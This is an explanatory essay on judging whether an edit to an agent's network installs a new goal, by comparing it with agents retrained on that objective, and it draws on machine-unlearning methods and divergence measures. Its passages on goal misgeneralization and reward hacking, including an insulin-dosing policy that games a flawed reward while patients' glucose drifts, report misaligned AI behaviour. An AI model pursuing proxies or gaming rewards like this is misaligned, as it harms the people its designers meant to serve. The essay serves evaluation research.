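# Comparing an edited agent with an agent retrained on the new objective

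## What the comparison asks

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Most current agents run on a neural network, and researchers can change how such an agent behaves without retraining it by overwriting some of the numbers inside the network. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed aligning AI systems this way, by finding the part of the network that searches for ways to reach a target and rewiring it to a target the developers choose. Small versions of the idea work to a degree. For example, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) partly redirected a maze-solving network by setting a single internal number.

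Suppose developers have trained an agent to find a red box. The red box is in the east room of a building, a blue box is in the west room, and the agent reliably walks east. The developers then edit its network, and it walks west to the blue box instead. One way to check whether the edit gave the agent a new goal is to train another agent to find the blue box and see whether the edited agent behaves like that one.

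### Networks, training and edits

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs probabilities for "left", "right", "up" and "down". The network's *weights* are its stored settings, which stay the same from one observation to the next. Its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes for each observation, layer by layer.

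*Reinforcement learning* sets the weights by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. For the box-finding agent, the reward might be 10 for touching the red box and 0 for everything else. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting position until the agent touches the box or time runs out. Training is partly random, for example in the initial weights and the actions the agent tries. A *random seed* is the number the computer uses to generate these random choices, and two training runs with different seeds give different weights and usually somewhat different policies. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network further, on a new reward or new data.

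An edit to the activations changes those values while the network runs and leaves the weights alone. Take the edit away and the unedited agent is back. A common tool is the *steering vector*, a fixed direction that researchers add to the activations at some layer. One recipe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is to average the layer's activations *h* over examples of the behaviour the researchers want, do the same for examples they do not want, and subtract:

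*v* = E(*h* | preferred) − E(*h* | unpreferred)

The researchers then replace *h* with *h* + α*v* during each run, where α sets the strength of the change. An edit to the weights persists across runs because the weights are stored.

The border between editing and training is blurry. In *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026), a reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward alone how to alter another network's weights. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues froze every weight of a language model and used reinforcement learning to find steering vectors.

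### Three explanations for the walk west

The edit may have changed the agent's goal, as the developers hope, so that it now seeks the blue box. Or it may have changed the agent's belief, meaning only the information about its surroundings that its network carries and uses to choose actions. The agent would then still seek the red box, but its network would encode that box as being in the west room. Or the edit may simply have made the agent more likely to go left, regardless of where the boxes are, and the blue box happened to be on the left.

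Some evidence suggests that an agent with a faulty map of its surroundings can appear to lack a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes toward a goal square. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information off a network's activations, to recover the model's map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This figure is rough because the probe identified only about 70% of the cells correctly, but it suggests that many of the wrong moves came from errors in the model's map.

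The clearest example involving a steering vector comes from Sinii and colleagues' work on mathematical problems. A vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and a fully trained one. Most of this gain came from making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt, the unsteered model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Someone who saw only the scores might have credited the vector with a much larger change in the model.

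The three explanations do not cover everything an edit can do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits to a box-pushing agent that changed its plan, meaning the squares and directions a probe could read off in advance. An agent's plan can change while its goal stays the same. *Searching for Goals*, a study of a small agent in a toy environment, reports a result somewhere between a push and a goal. It found "goal-conditioned reflexes" that edits could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that edits could redirect.

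In the original building, all three explanations predict the same walk. Other buildings separate them:

| Situation | The goal is now the blue box | The network encodes the red box as being in the west room | "Left" is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original building | Walks west | Walks west | Walks west |
| Blue box moved to the north room | Walks north | Walks west | Walks west |
| Wall across the direct way west | Goes round the wall | Goes round the wall | Stays against the wall |

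The predictions depend on how the developers describe the new goal. If they had meant "go to the west room", an agent whose belief had changed would pass both extra checks. Only its behavior after arriving, with no red box in sight, might then reveal the changed belief.

The notation in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), a paper on human preferences, can express this ambiguity in a general form. The paper splits a policy π into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour, so that *p*(*R*) = π. Any pair that yields the policy is a candidate explanation. For example, a planner that does as well as possible at reaching the blue box and a planner that does as badly as possible at avoiding it produce the same path. People face a milder version of this ambiguity when they watch each other. In an experiment in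 *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people had to explain an agent's behaviour without knowing its tastes or whether its beliefs were accurate, and both preferences and false beliefs ranked high among their explanations.

### What "goal" means here

Here, a goal is an objective that predicts an agent's behaviour across many situations, including new ones. Having a goal in this sense implies nothing about what the agent feels or intends.

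*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the predictive idea into a number. It defines a system as goal-directed toward a utility function (a score for outcomes) to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this function" predicts what the system does. In its example, a mouse must go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

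This measure covers only the situations in which somebody runs the agent. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the limit, and suggest that true goals would still predict behaviour when circumstances change, while spurious ones would not. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) had already shown, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that goals which predict the same behaviour in training can predict very different behaviour elsewhere. They trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same play. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. Placing the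 coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Watching for longer in the same circumstances would not have helped, and Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show why in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They imagine a medical AI that knows exactly what each of two treatments does for ordinary patients, and ask which it would prescribe to patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. They construct two internal models that agree on everything observable in ordinary patients. With blood pressure fixed, one model gives treatment 1 an average outcome of 0.8 and treatment 0 an average of 0.2. The other gives treatment 0 an average of 0.8 and treatment 1 an average of 0.4. An observer who has seen only ordinary patients therefore cannot know which treatment the AI will favour. Bellot and colleagues also prove a condition under which an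 observer can rule out at least one decision. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstance was already common in the observed data.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the more basic objection that goals have no natural level of description. A mouse's goal could be described as getting cheese, getting this piece of cheese, or ending its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is mostly tolerable when judging an edit, because the developers have to say which goal they meant to install and can then test whether the edited agent fits that written objective. But the problem returns when they choose the test situations. If every test building contains one red box and one blue box, the tests can't distinguish "find the blue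 box" from "find the box that isn't red".

### Why train another agent

An agent trained for the blue box, with the same network design and training algorithm as the edited one, is a fairer standard than the best possible policy because it shows what an imperfect blue-box-seeker does. Differences from the best policy can reflect an agent's goal, its skill, or both. Arghal and colleagues computed optimal moves with a path-search algorithm and checked the model's moves against them. Agreement fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids, 7 squares by 7, to 78.7% on grids of 15 by 15, although the task was the same. The trained agent also supplies a probability for every action in every situation, which a bare statement of the goal does not.

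Langosco and colleagues came close to this idea when defining their terms. They suggested modeling how an agent with reward *R* behaves by training a reinforcement-learning algorithm on *R* and collecting the resulting trajectories, or sequences of situations and actions. They called this intractable in practice, but their definition covers a whole space of possible rewards, and they were not testing edits. Judging one edit takes one reward and a limited number of training runs. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove the influence of particular training data, make a similar comparison when they check their results against a model retrained without those data.

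### The test in five steps

In full, the comparison goes like this:

1. **Write down the target objective**, the goal that the edit should install, as a reward function or a training set. Here it could be 10 for touching the blue box and 0 otherwise.
2. **Train reference agents on that objective**, several of them, with different random seeds. They may start from random weights or from the unedited agent.
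3. **Choose the situations for the comparison.** These should include some that are new to both agents and some in which the rival explanations predict different actions.
4. **Measure the distance between the policies**, that is, how much the edited agent's action probabilities, or the behaviour they lead to, differ from those of the reference agents.
5. **Compare the distance with an equivalence margin**, the largest distance that still counts as behaving alike. The testers fix it before they see the result, since otherwise they could draw the line wherever the result happened to fall.

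The edited agent passes when *D*(π_edited, π_reference) ≤ ε, where *D* is the distance over the chosen situations and ε is the margin. The five steps all exist in separate lines of research, but no known study combines them on a reinforcement-learning agent.

A reference agent here is one that has already learned the new objective, and a successful edit should bring the edited agent close to it. The term can mislead readers who know how language models are trained from human feedback, where the "reference policy" is the starting model and a penalty keeps the model in training from drifting too far from it.

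### Two premises

A distance between policies is a fact about behaviour. To get from there to a claim about goals, a tester needs one of two premises:

- An agent whose goal had changed to the target objective would behave like the reference agent.
- An agent that behaves like the reference agent has had its goal changed to the target objective.

A large distance proves that the edit failed to change the goal only if a changed goal would produce matching behaviour. Treating a small distance as success requires the converse, that matching behaviour shows the goal has changed. Either assumption can be false, and neither implies the other, so a tester can consistently trust a mismatch but doubt a match, or the reverse.

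## Choosing and training the reference agent

The result of the test depends on which agent the developers train as the reference. Researchers in machine unlearning have already defined what a comparison with a retrained model should involve, and their definitions partly apply to edited agents.

### Retraining as the standard in machine unlearning

Suppose a hospital has trained a network on its patients' records, and one patient asks the hospital to remove hers. Deleting her records doesn't remove what the network learned from them. The hospital could train a new network on the remaining records. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes this as the field's "gold standard". Since it requires a whole training run, researchers look for changes to the existing network that take less compute, and judge them by how closely the result resembles a retrained network.

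Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the usual definitions. Let *D* be the original training set, *F* the "forget set" to remove, and *D* ∖ *F* what remains. Depending on the random seed, training on *D* ∖ *F* can produce many different networks, some more likely than others. Write Θ_R for a network drawn from this distribution and Θ′ for a network that the unlearning procedure produces. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every choice of *D* and *F*,

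𝓛(Θ′) = 𝓛(Θ_R)

where 𝓛 stands for the probability distribution over networks. No particular pair of networks has to be identical.

Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large networks, so most researchers settle for *approximate* unlearning:

Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Dist measures the distance between distributions, and τ is a tolerance. Dist can compare the networks' weights or their behaviour. Yoon and colleagues accept many choices of Dist, provided the baseline is always a network retrained on *D* ∖ *F*.

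One widely used version borrows its form from differential privacy, a standard for limiting how much a program's output reveals about any one person. It requires, for every set *S* of possible networks, that

Pr(Θ′ ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Θ_R ∈ *S*) + δ
and
Pr(Θ_R ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(Θ′ ∈ *S*) + δ

This ε bounds a ratio of probabilities and is not the equivalence margin. For example, *S* could be the set of all networks that turn left at a certain junction. If 40% of retrained networks turn left there, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between about 35% and 45% of unlearned networks must also turn left.

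Estimating whole distributions takes many training runs. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use a simpler criterion for a single pair of networks. The average squared distance between the two networks' predictions on the same test inputs must stay below a threshold. This criterion has the same form as *D*(π_edited, π_reference) ≤ ε, but the result depends on which retrained network is used.

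*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) extends the exact standard to a reinforcement learner that meets one user per episode, such as a recommender system. After a deletion, the learner's output must have the same distribution as if a dummy user had taken the deleted user's place from the start. This is harder to define than deleting a row from a dataset, because the learner's choices determine what data it collects. Without the deleted user, it might have made different recommendations to every later user. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore represent each user as a tree of responses to every possible sequence of recommendations. In expectation, their deletion method takes a fraction ρ√(ln *T*) of the computation needed for retraining, where *T* is the number of episodes. A smaller ρ reduces this computation but weakens their guarantee on how well the system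 learns. The method applies to problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

### Forgetting and failing

A network that has forgotten an example can still classify it correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes from which two circles and a star are removed. The retrained network still classifies the missing circles correctly because many other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars do. Unlearning aims to match the retrained network, so an unlearned network that misclassified the circles would have failed.

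Yoon and colleagues argue that much research on language models has neglected the comparison with a retrained model. Common evaluations test a model with questions about the deleted material and count an answer as a success if it no longer resembles the correct one. A model that refuses every question scores very well, although a retrained model might get some answers partly right. Without a reference model, they write, falling scores "primarily reflect output control". The TOFU benchmark includes a retrained model and a statistical test against it, but several later papers that used TOFU left out the retrained model.

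Yoon and colleagues' best example is a model trained, without permission, on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model. The developer later has to remove the influence of that data. The model could refuse every question in the dataset while keeping the general mathematical skill it gained from it. The developer needs a model trained without the data to know how much of that skill should remain. They also cite studies in which paraphrased questions or a little fine-tuning brought back material that had supposedly been removed from a model.

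This argument is convincing for deletion, where the claim is about what would have happened without the data. Yoon and colleagues do not extend it to edits, because they treat editing facts as a different aim that researchers should assess on its own terms. Developers who claim only that their agent now walks west need no reference agent. But if they claim that it has a new goal, they are predicting what it will do in other buildings. Recording that it no longer walks east is weak evidence for that prediction, just as counting refusals is weak evidence of deletion.

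### From deleting data to installing a goal

Triantafillou and colleagues compare unlearning with model editing, which changes particular facts or behaviours. They briefly suggest that the reference for an edit could be a model trained on the desired facts from the start. They leave the details to future work, and there are many to settle when the edit changes an agent's goal.

A deletion request mostly determines the reference. The new training set is the old one minus the forget set, and everything else about training can stay the same. There is still some choice about what to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish retraining without the listed examples from retraining without every example of the behaviour they represent, and the two can produce very different models. Yoon and colleagues note that a request to "forget Stephen King" could refer to his biography, his novels, quotations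 from them or discussions of film versions.

A new goal leaves much more of the reward function open. For example, developers might edit an agent trained to collect red objects so that it collects blue ones instead. Rewarding the reference agent with one point per blue object seems natural, but the developers must also decide what a red object is worth. If it is worth zero points, the reference agent will pick up any red objects in its path, and if it is worth minus one, the agent will walk around them. Both reference agents fit the description "collect blue objects", but an edited agent that matches one will differ from the other.

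The developers also have to choose the rooms in which the reference agent trains. If red and blue objects seldom appear together, the agent gets little practice in choosing between them. Small changes to the mix of rooms can matter, as Langosco and colleagues found when they moved the coin in 2% of their levels. The developers also have to decide how long to train the agent. The old training run shows how long it took to learn to collect red objects, but learning to collect blue ones may take more or less time.

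### An objection from reinforcement unlearning

In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reject the retrained agent as a standard. They want an agent to forget a whole environment, such as a private home, so that nobody can reconstruct its layout by watching the agent move. They define forgetting as performing worse in that environment.

Ye and colleagues' experiments show why they depart from the usual definition. They trained agents in grid worlds, simulated homes and 3D mazes, then retrained them from scratch without the unwanted environment. The retrained agent did almost as well there as the original, because the general rules it had learned in the other environments, such as avoiding obstacles and heading for the target, were enough. Retraining had therefore failed by their definition. One of their methods instead fine-tunes the agent to earn less reward in the unwanted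 environment while keeping its behaviour elsewhere. In the grid world, this raised the average number of steps to the target from 19.34 to 55.8 and lowered the average reward from −44 to −273.5.

This definition doesn't specify how much an agent should forget. The retrained agent found its way without ever having seen the environment, so an agent that needs almost three times as many steps is doing worse than one with no knowledge of the environment. An agent could even satisfy the definition by learning exactly where the target is and staying away from it. Ye and colleagues consider a related risk, that an observer who knows the agent avoids reward could infer the layout, and reply that the randomness in their methods obscures the pattern.

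*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) argues that unlearning should make an image classifier treat deleted images as it treats images it has never seen, and that degrading its performance should not be the aim. As a stand-in for the retrained network, the method uses the original network's average predictions on unseen images from the same classes. It then trains the classifier to give similar predictions on the deleted images.

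Ye and colleagues still make some use of reference agents. Their measure of "forget quality" compares how often the unlearned agent and a retrained one choose wrong actions. They also trained another agent from scratch with the learning signal inverted in the unwanted environment, so that it learned to do badly there and well everywhere else. That agent did meet their definition. It is in effect a reference agent for that objective, which the ordinary retrained agent didn't share. The dispute is therefore mostly about which objective to specify, and the case for comparing with a trained agent still holds.

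When an edit is meant to install a new goal, poor performance on the old goal is weak evidence that the edit worked. An agent that stops collecting red objects may now seek blue ones, or it may be broken.

### From scratch, fine-tuned, or through the input

The developers can make the reference agent in three ways, and the choice can reverse the verdict. To see how, give the red-object agent a few more features. It sees only nearby squares. In its training rooms, red objects always lay on open floor while some blue ones lay behind doors, so it never learned to open doors. It also has a habit of following the left-hand wall when it sees no object. Suppose the edit works fairly well, and the various agents then behave like this:

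| Agent | Blue object in sight | Blue object behind a door | No object in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Ignores it | Leaves the door shut | Follows the left wall |
| Edited | Collects it | Leaves the door shut | Follows the left wall |
| From-scratch reference | Collects it | Opens the door and collects it | Depends on the seed |
| Fine-tuned reference, short training | Collects it | Leaves the door shut | Follows the left wall |
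| Fine-tuned reference, long training | Collects it | Opens the door and collects it | Often follows the left wall |
| Input reference | Collects it | Leaves the door shut | Follows the left wall |

A *from-scratch reference* starts from random weights. The developers keep the architecture, the training algorithm and the rooms, and change only the reward. This requires a full training run for every seed. This type of reference most resembles the unlearning standard, and it tests whether the edited agent behaves like one that has never had any other goal. Since the two agents share no training history, inherited habits can't produce a match. But a mismatch may have little to do with goals. Here the edited agent differs from the reference at every door because it lacks a skill, and along the walls because of an arbitrary habit.

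For a *fine-tuned reference*, the developers continue training the unedited agent with the blue-object reward. The reference then shares the edited agent's starting weights, architecture and rooms, and it usually needs less training than a new agent would. The comparison tests whether the edit had the same effect as further training, which is useful to know when choosing between the two methods. However, the result depends on when training stops. The reference leaves doors shut after a short run, as the edited agent does, but opens them after a long one. With no further training, the reference is the unedited agent, so an edit that changed nothing would pass.

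The order of the agent's earlier training can matter too. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same language models on the same four datasets in different orders, then had each copy unlearn one of the four, a safety dataset. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, unlearning by gradient ascent (training in reverse on the forget set) lowered the average log-probability of refusals by between 5.3 and 7.9 when the safety data had come earlier in training, but by only 0.18 when it had come last. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the gap between two such copies eventually grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so the copies cannot both stay close to the same retrained model.

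These results cover unlearning methods that use only the forget set, so they don't show that fine-tuning toward a new reward is equally sensitive. But they are a good reason to start each fine-tuned reference from the same agent that the developers edited, because an agent trained on the same data in a different order may respond differently to fine-tuning.

An *input reference* is the unedited agent with the new goal supplied through what it observes. If the agent takes instructions, the developers change "collect red" to "collect blue". The agent in the table takes none, but they can exchange the two colours in everything it sees:

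π_input(*a* | *o*) = π_unedited(*a* | σ(*o*))

Here *o* is the observation, *a* is an action, and σ swaps red and blue. This requires no training, and the agent's weights, skills and habits stay the same. The comparison tests whether the edit has the same effect as an ordinary change of input, and the table shows a perfect match.

The colour swap, however, makes blue objects look red, so the unedited agent still seeks red objects but has a false belief about which objects are red. An edited agent that matches its behaviour may also have a changed belief and an unchanged goal. Using an instruction instead avoids this problem, provided the unedited agent reliably follows instructions, including for colours it has rarely had to collect.

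In this example, the edited agent matches the input reference, fails against the from-scratch reference, and passes or fails against the fine-tuned reference depending on how long that reference was trained. Which comparison is relevant depends on what the developers claim. If they claim that the edit redirected the agent's existing skills toward blue objects, the shut doors don't undermine the claim, and the input reference or a briefly fine-tuned one is a fair comparison. If they claim that the edit can replace training an agent for blue objects, the shut doors are evidence against the claim. If possible, the developers should use more than one kind of reference. If the edited agent matched the input reference but not the from-scratch one, that would suggest it is missing skills, and the developers could check this by repeating the comparison in rooms without doors.

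### What to match and report

*Not Every Subject Should Stay* (Vedernikov, 2026) is a good model for the comparison. It describes removing the influence of three people from a network that rates how engaged a person on video looks, because their clips seemed to be harming it. The reference was a network retrained from scratch without those people, with the same architecture, preprocessing and optimisation procedure, so that only the data differed. A short update to the original network recovered 89.3% of retraining's improvement on one dataset and 92.5% on another, with about a quarter of the computation. Calculating these percentages requires the original network as a baseline. Comparisons of edited agents also need the unedited agent as a baseline, because a small distance to the reference is much stronger evidence that the edit worked if the unedited agent was far away.

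*Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) started all methods from the same trained image classifiers and gave them the same lists of 5,000 images to forget out of 50,000. For the final checks, it also retrained the references with the same random seeds as the originals.

The developers can usually give the reference agent the same architecture, algorithm and environments as the unedited agent, but they often can't match both training length and competence. Suppose the unedited agent collects 90% of the red objects after 10 million steps, and a blue-object agent, which has to learn about doors, collects only 60% after the same number. Training it until it reaches 90% might take 25 million steps. Matching competence is better for comparing goals, because otherwise the reference agent's lower skill adds to the measured distance between it and the edited agent.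 Matching length makes sense when the question is how much an agent can learn in a given number of steps. Either way, the developers should report the reference agent's training length and competence, along with the edited agent's score on the target objective.

Researchers should also fix the stopping rule in advance. For example, they might stop when the reference agent's score in a separate set of rooms has not improved over ten checks. They must not choose the stopping point by when the reference agent is closest to the edited agent, because a fine-tuned reference can come close to the edited agent during training and then move away.

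The number of seeds needs more thought than it usually gets. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate the seed that trained the original network from the seed of the unlearning run. With *I* original networks and *J* unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

(1/*I*) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / *J*)

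where σ²_train is the variance due to the original training and σ²_unlearn the variance due to unlearning. Many researchers use one original network and repeat only the unlearning. Suppose σ²_train is 16 and σ²_unlearn is 4. Editing one agent ten times leaves a variance of 16.4, while editing ten separately trained agents once each reduces it to 2.

Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 networks for each case in their image experiments. One deterministic method, SSD, always gave the same result on the same network, but its accuracy on the forgotten data varied between networks with a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points. A fixed steering vector is also deterministic, so adding it repeatedly to one agent doesn't show whether it would work on another. The number of seeds needed depends on the method. Lanyon and colleagues calculated that estimating accuracy on the forgotten data with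 a 95% confidence interval two points wide took one original network for the steadiest methods and an average of 1,749 for SSD.

Results that share original networks are also less independent than they look. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* pools nine combinations of seeds and forget sets, but gives no standard errors because those combinations share trained networks. Developers who edit one agent in nine ways should likewise not treat the results as nine independent samples. They also need several reference agents to estimate the spread across seeds, however many agents they edit.

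Finally, researchers should record how they trained each reference agent, because the weights may not reveal it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that, under a standard training method, two different datasets can sometimes produce the same model. It concludes that anyone verifying a deletion has to check the procedure as well as the model. Anyone verifying that a reference agent was trained only on the target objective likewise needs to check how it was trained.

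### Writing down the objective before tuning the edit

An edit has settings to tune, such as the layer, the strength α and the examples used to compute a steering vector. Developers typically try many combinations and keep one that looks good. If they write down the target objective only afterwards, they can word it to match whatever the edit did.

Suppose the edit was meant to make the agent collect blue objects, but the edited agent also collects green ones. Its developers might then write the objective as "collect anything that isn't red", train a reference agent on that, and report a close match, even though the edit failed to do what they wanted. Any edited agent could pass the test this way, because somebody can always write a reward function that gives one point for each action the edited agent would most probably have taken. A reference agent trained on that reward will closely match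 the edited agent, even if the edited agent only walks in circles.

The written objective should therefore specify what red objects are worth, whether purple counts as blue, and in which rooms the goal should hold. The developers can then tune the edit in one set of rooms and run the comparison in another. They shouldn't use the distance to the reference agent in the test rooms to guide the tuning, because the edit may then just copy the reference there. A similar selection effect occurred in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, where the choice of settings favoured one method, DPL. The paper warns readers not to treat that choice as one made on held-out data.

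Developers can still change their minds. If the green objects lead them to decide that the goal should have been "anything that isn't red", they can write that goal down, train new reference agents on it, and test the edit again in rooms they haven't yet used.

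## Measuring how far apart two policies are

The testers now need to compute *D*(π_edited, π_reference), and the usual methods can give completely different results for the same two agents. The methods differ mainly in how much of an agent's behaviour they measure, from a single decision to the score over a whole episode.

### One decision

Suppose an agent stands at a junction where it can only turn right or left, and the blue box is to the right. The reference agent turns right with probability 0.95, the edited agent with probability 0.80 and the unedited agent with probability 0.05. The simplest measure is *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two agents' action probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1. The total variation between the reference and edited agents is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, and between the reference and unedited agents it is 0.90. A value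 of 0.15 means the two agents must choose different actions at least 15% of the time, however the testers pair up their random choices.

The other common measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two agents' probabilities, using the first agent's probabilities as weights. For the reference and edited agents,

KL(reference ‖ edited) = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.094

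KL divergence is measured here in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The unedited agent's divergence from the reference is about 2.65 nats. The edited agent is 6 times closer to the reference than the unedited agent by total variation, and 28 times closer by KL. A claim that an edit closed most of the gap therefore means little unless the developers name the measure.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, place KL and total variation in one family, the *f*-divergences:

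*D_f*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *q*(*a*) *f*(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))

where *f* is a convex function. Choosing *f*(*u*) = *u* ln *u* gives KL, and *f*(*u*) = ½∣*u* − 1∣ gives total variation. With *p* for the reference agent and *q* for the agent under test, the main members of the family give these values at the junction:

| Measure | Formula | Edited agent | Unedited agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ ∣*p* − *q*∣ | 0.15 | 0.90 |
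| KL | Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*) | 0.094 | 2.65 |
| Reverse KL | Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*) | 0.14 | 2.65 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), with *m* = ½(*p* + *q*) | 0.027 | 0.49 |
| χ² | Σ *p*²/*q* − 1 | 0.14 | 17.1 |

KL depends on the order of the two agents, so it isn't strictly a distance, and the choice of order can matter a great deal. Ke and colleagues imagine a racing driver who steers left of an obstacle on some laps and right of it on others. A learner that minimises KL(driver ‖ learner) may blend the two and drive into the obstacle, because this direction heavily penalises leaving out something the driver does but has no explicit penalty for adding something the driver never does. Reverse KL, KL(learner ‖ driver), has the opposite bias and tends to produce a learner that always passes on the same side.

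Different measures can disagree about which edited agent is closer to the reference. Suppose the reference agent passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. One edited agent always passes on the left. Another passes on the left 40% of the time, on the right 40% of the time, and walks into the obstacle the remaining 20%. KL from the reference is infinite for the agent that always goes left and 0.22 for the one that sometimes hits the obstacle. Total variation is also lower for the agent that hits the obstacle, at 0.2 compared with 0.5. Reverse KL gives the sensible ranking here, with 0.69 for the agent that always goes left and infinity for the one that hits the obstacle. A neural policy usually gives every action at least a tiny probability, so in practice these infinities become large finite numbers that depend on a few very rare actions.

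Reverse KL gives the right result in this case only because the reference agent never hits obstacles. None of these formulas includes an action's consequences.

### A whole episode

Small differences in single decisions add up. The probability that an agent with policy π produces a particular trajectory τ is

*P*_π(τ) = *P*(*s*₀) ∏ π(*a_t* | *s_t*) *P*(*s*_{*t*+1} | *s_t*, *a_t*)

where *s_t* is the state at step *t* and *a_t* the action. Two agents in the same building face the same consequences for the same action, so when the testers divide one trajectory probability by the other, every factor that describes the building cancels. Only the policies remain, and the KL between whole trajectories becomes

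KL(trajectories) = E_π [ Σ_t KL(π(· | *s_t*) ‖ π′(· | *s_t*)) ]

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove this identity for agents that hold conversations of several turns. The identity also applies to a language model writing a single answer, where each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the environment appends it to the text. Testers can therefore estimate the KL between two models' whole answers by sampling answers from one model and adding up the KL at each token.

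Testers average the KL divergence over the states that the first policy visits, so the direction they choose determines which states they compare the policies on. KL(reference ‖ edited) is an average over states from the reference agent's episodes, and KL(edited ‖ reference) is an average over states from the edited agent's.

Suppose the reference agent follows one fixed route of 20 steps, and the edited agent takes the same action at each step with probability 0.95. The edited agent completes the identical route with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Total variation is 0.05 at each step but 0.64 over the whole episode, and KL grows from 0.051 nats to 1.03. Ke and colleagues show that, in general, total variation over trajectories is at most the number of steps times the average total variation per step. Here that bound is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is uninformative because total variation can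 never exceed 1. To compare routes of different lengths, Mini and colleagues used the geometric mean of the action probabilities along each route, which in this example is 0.95 for any route length.

Even a distance as large as 0.64 might not mean a serious mismatch. An edited agent that sidesteps once and then returns to the route follows a different trajectory, but it may still reach the blue box a moment later.

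### Where the agent spends its time

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state, or taking each action in each state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the state-action version as

μ_π(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) E_π [ Σ_t γ^*t* · 1{*s_t* = *s*, *a_t* = *a*} ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a* at time *t*, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps get less weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For short episodes, the testers can skip the discounting and count steps. They can then apply any of the divergences above to the two agents' occupancies instead of their action probabilities.

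Laidlaw and colleagues give a good example of why the choice of measure matters. They study *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function but does badly at what its designers wanted. One remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from a trusted base policy, and they compared ways of measuring that movement. In a simulation of diabetes patients, the flawed reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One trained policy stayed close to the base policy in its action probabilities, tending to give only slightly less insulin. But the small shortfalls accumulated, and the patients' blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

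The scores are consistent with this account. On the true health objective, in thousands, the base policy scored −72.6. With a χ² penalty on action distance, the best result was −74.8, slightly worse than no training. With a χ² penalty on state-action occupancy, it was −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on action distance can guarantee a minimum level of true reward in general. The simulation concerns reward hacking rather than edits, but an edited agent could likewise differ from its reference by a percent or two in every state and still end up in different states.

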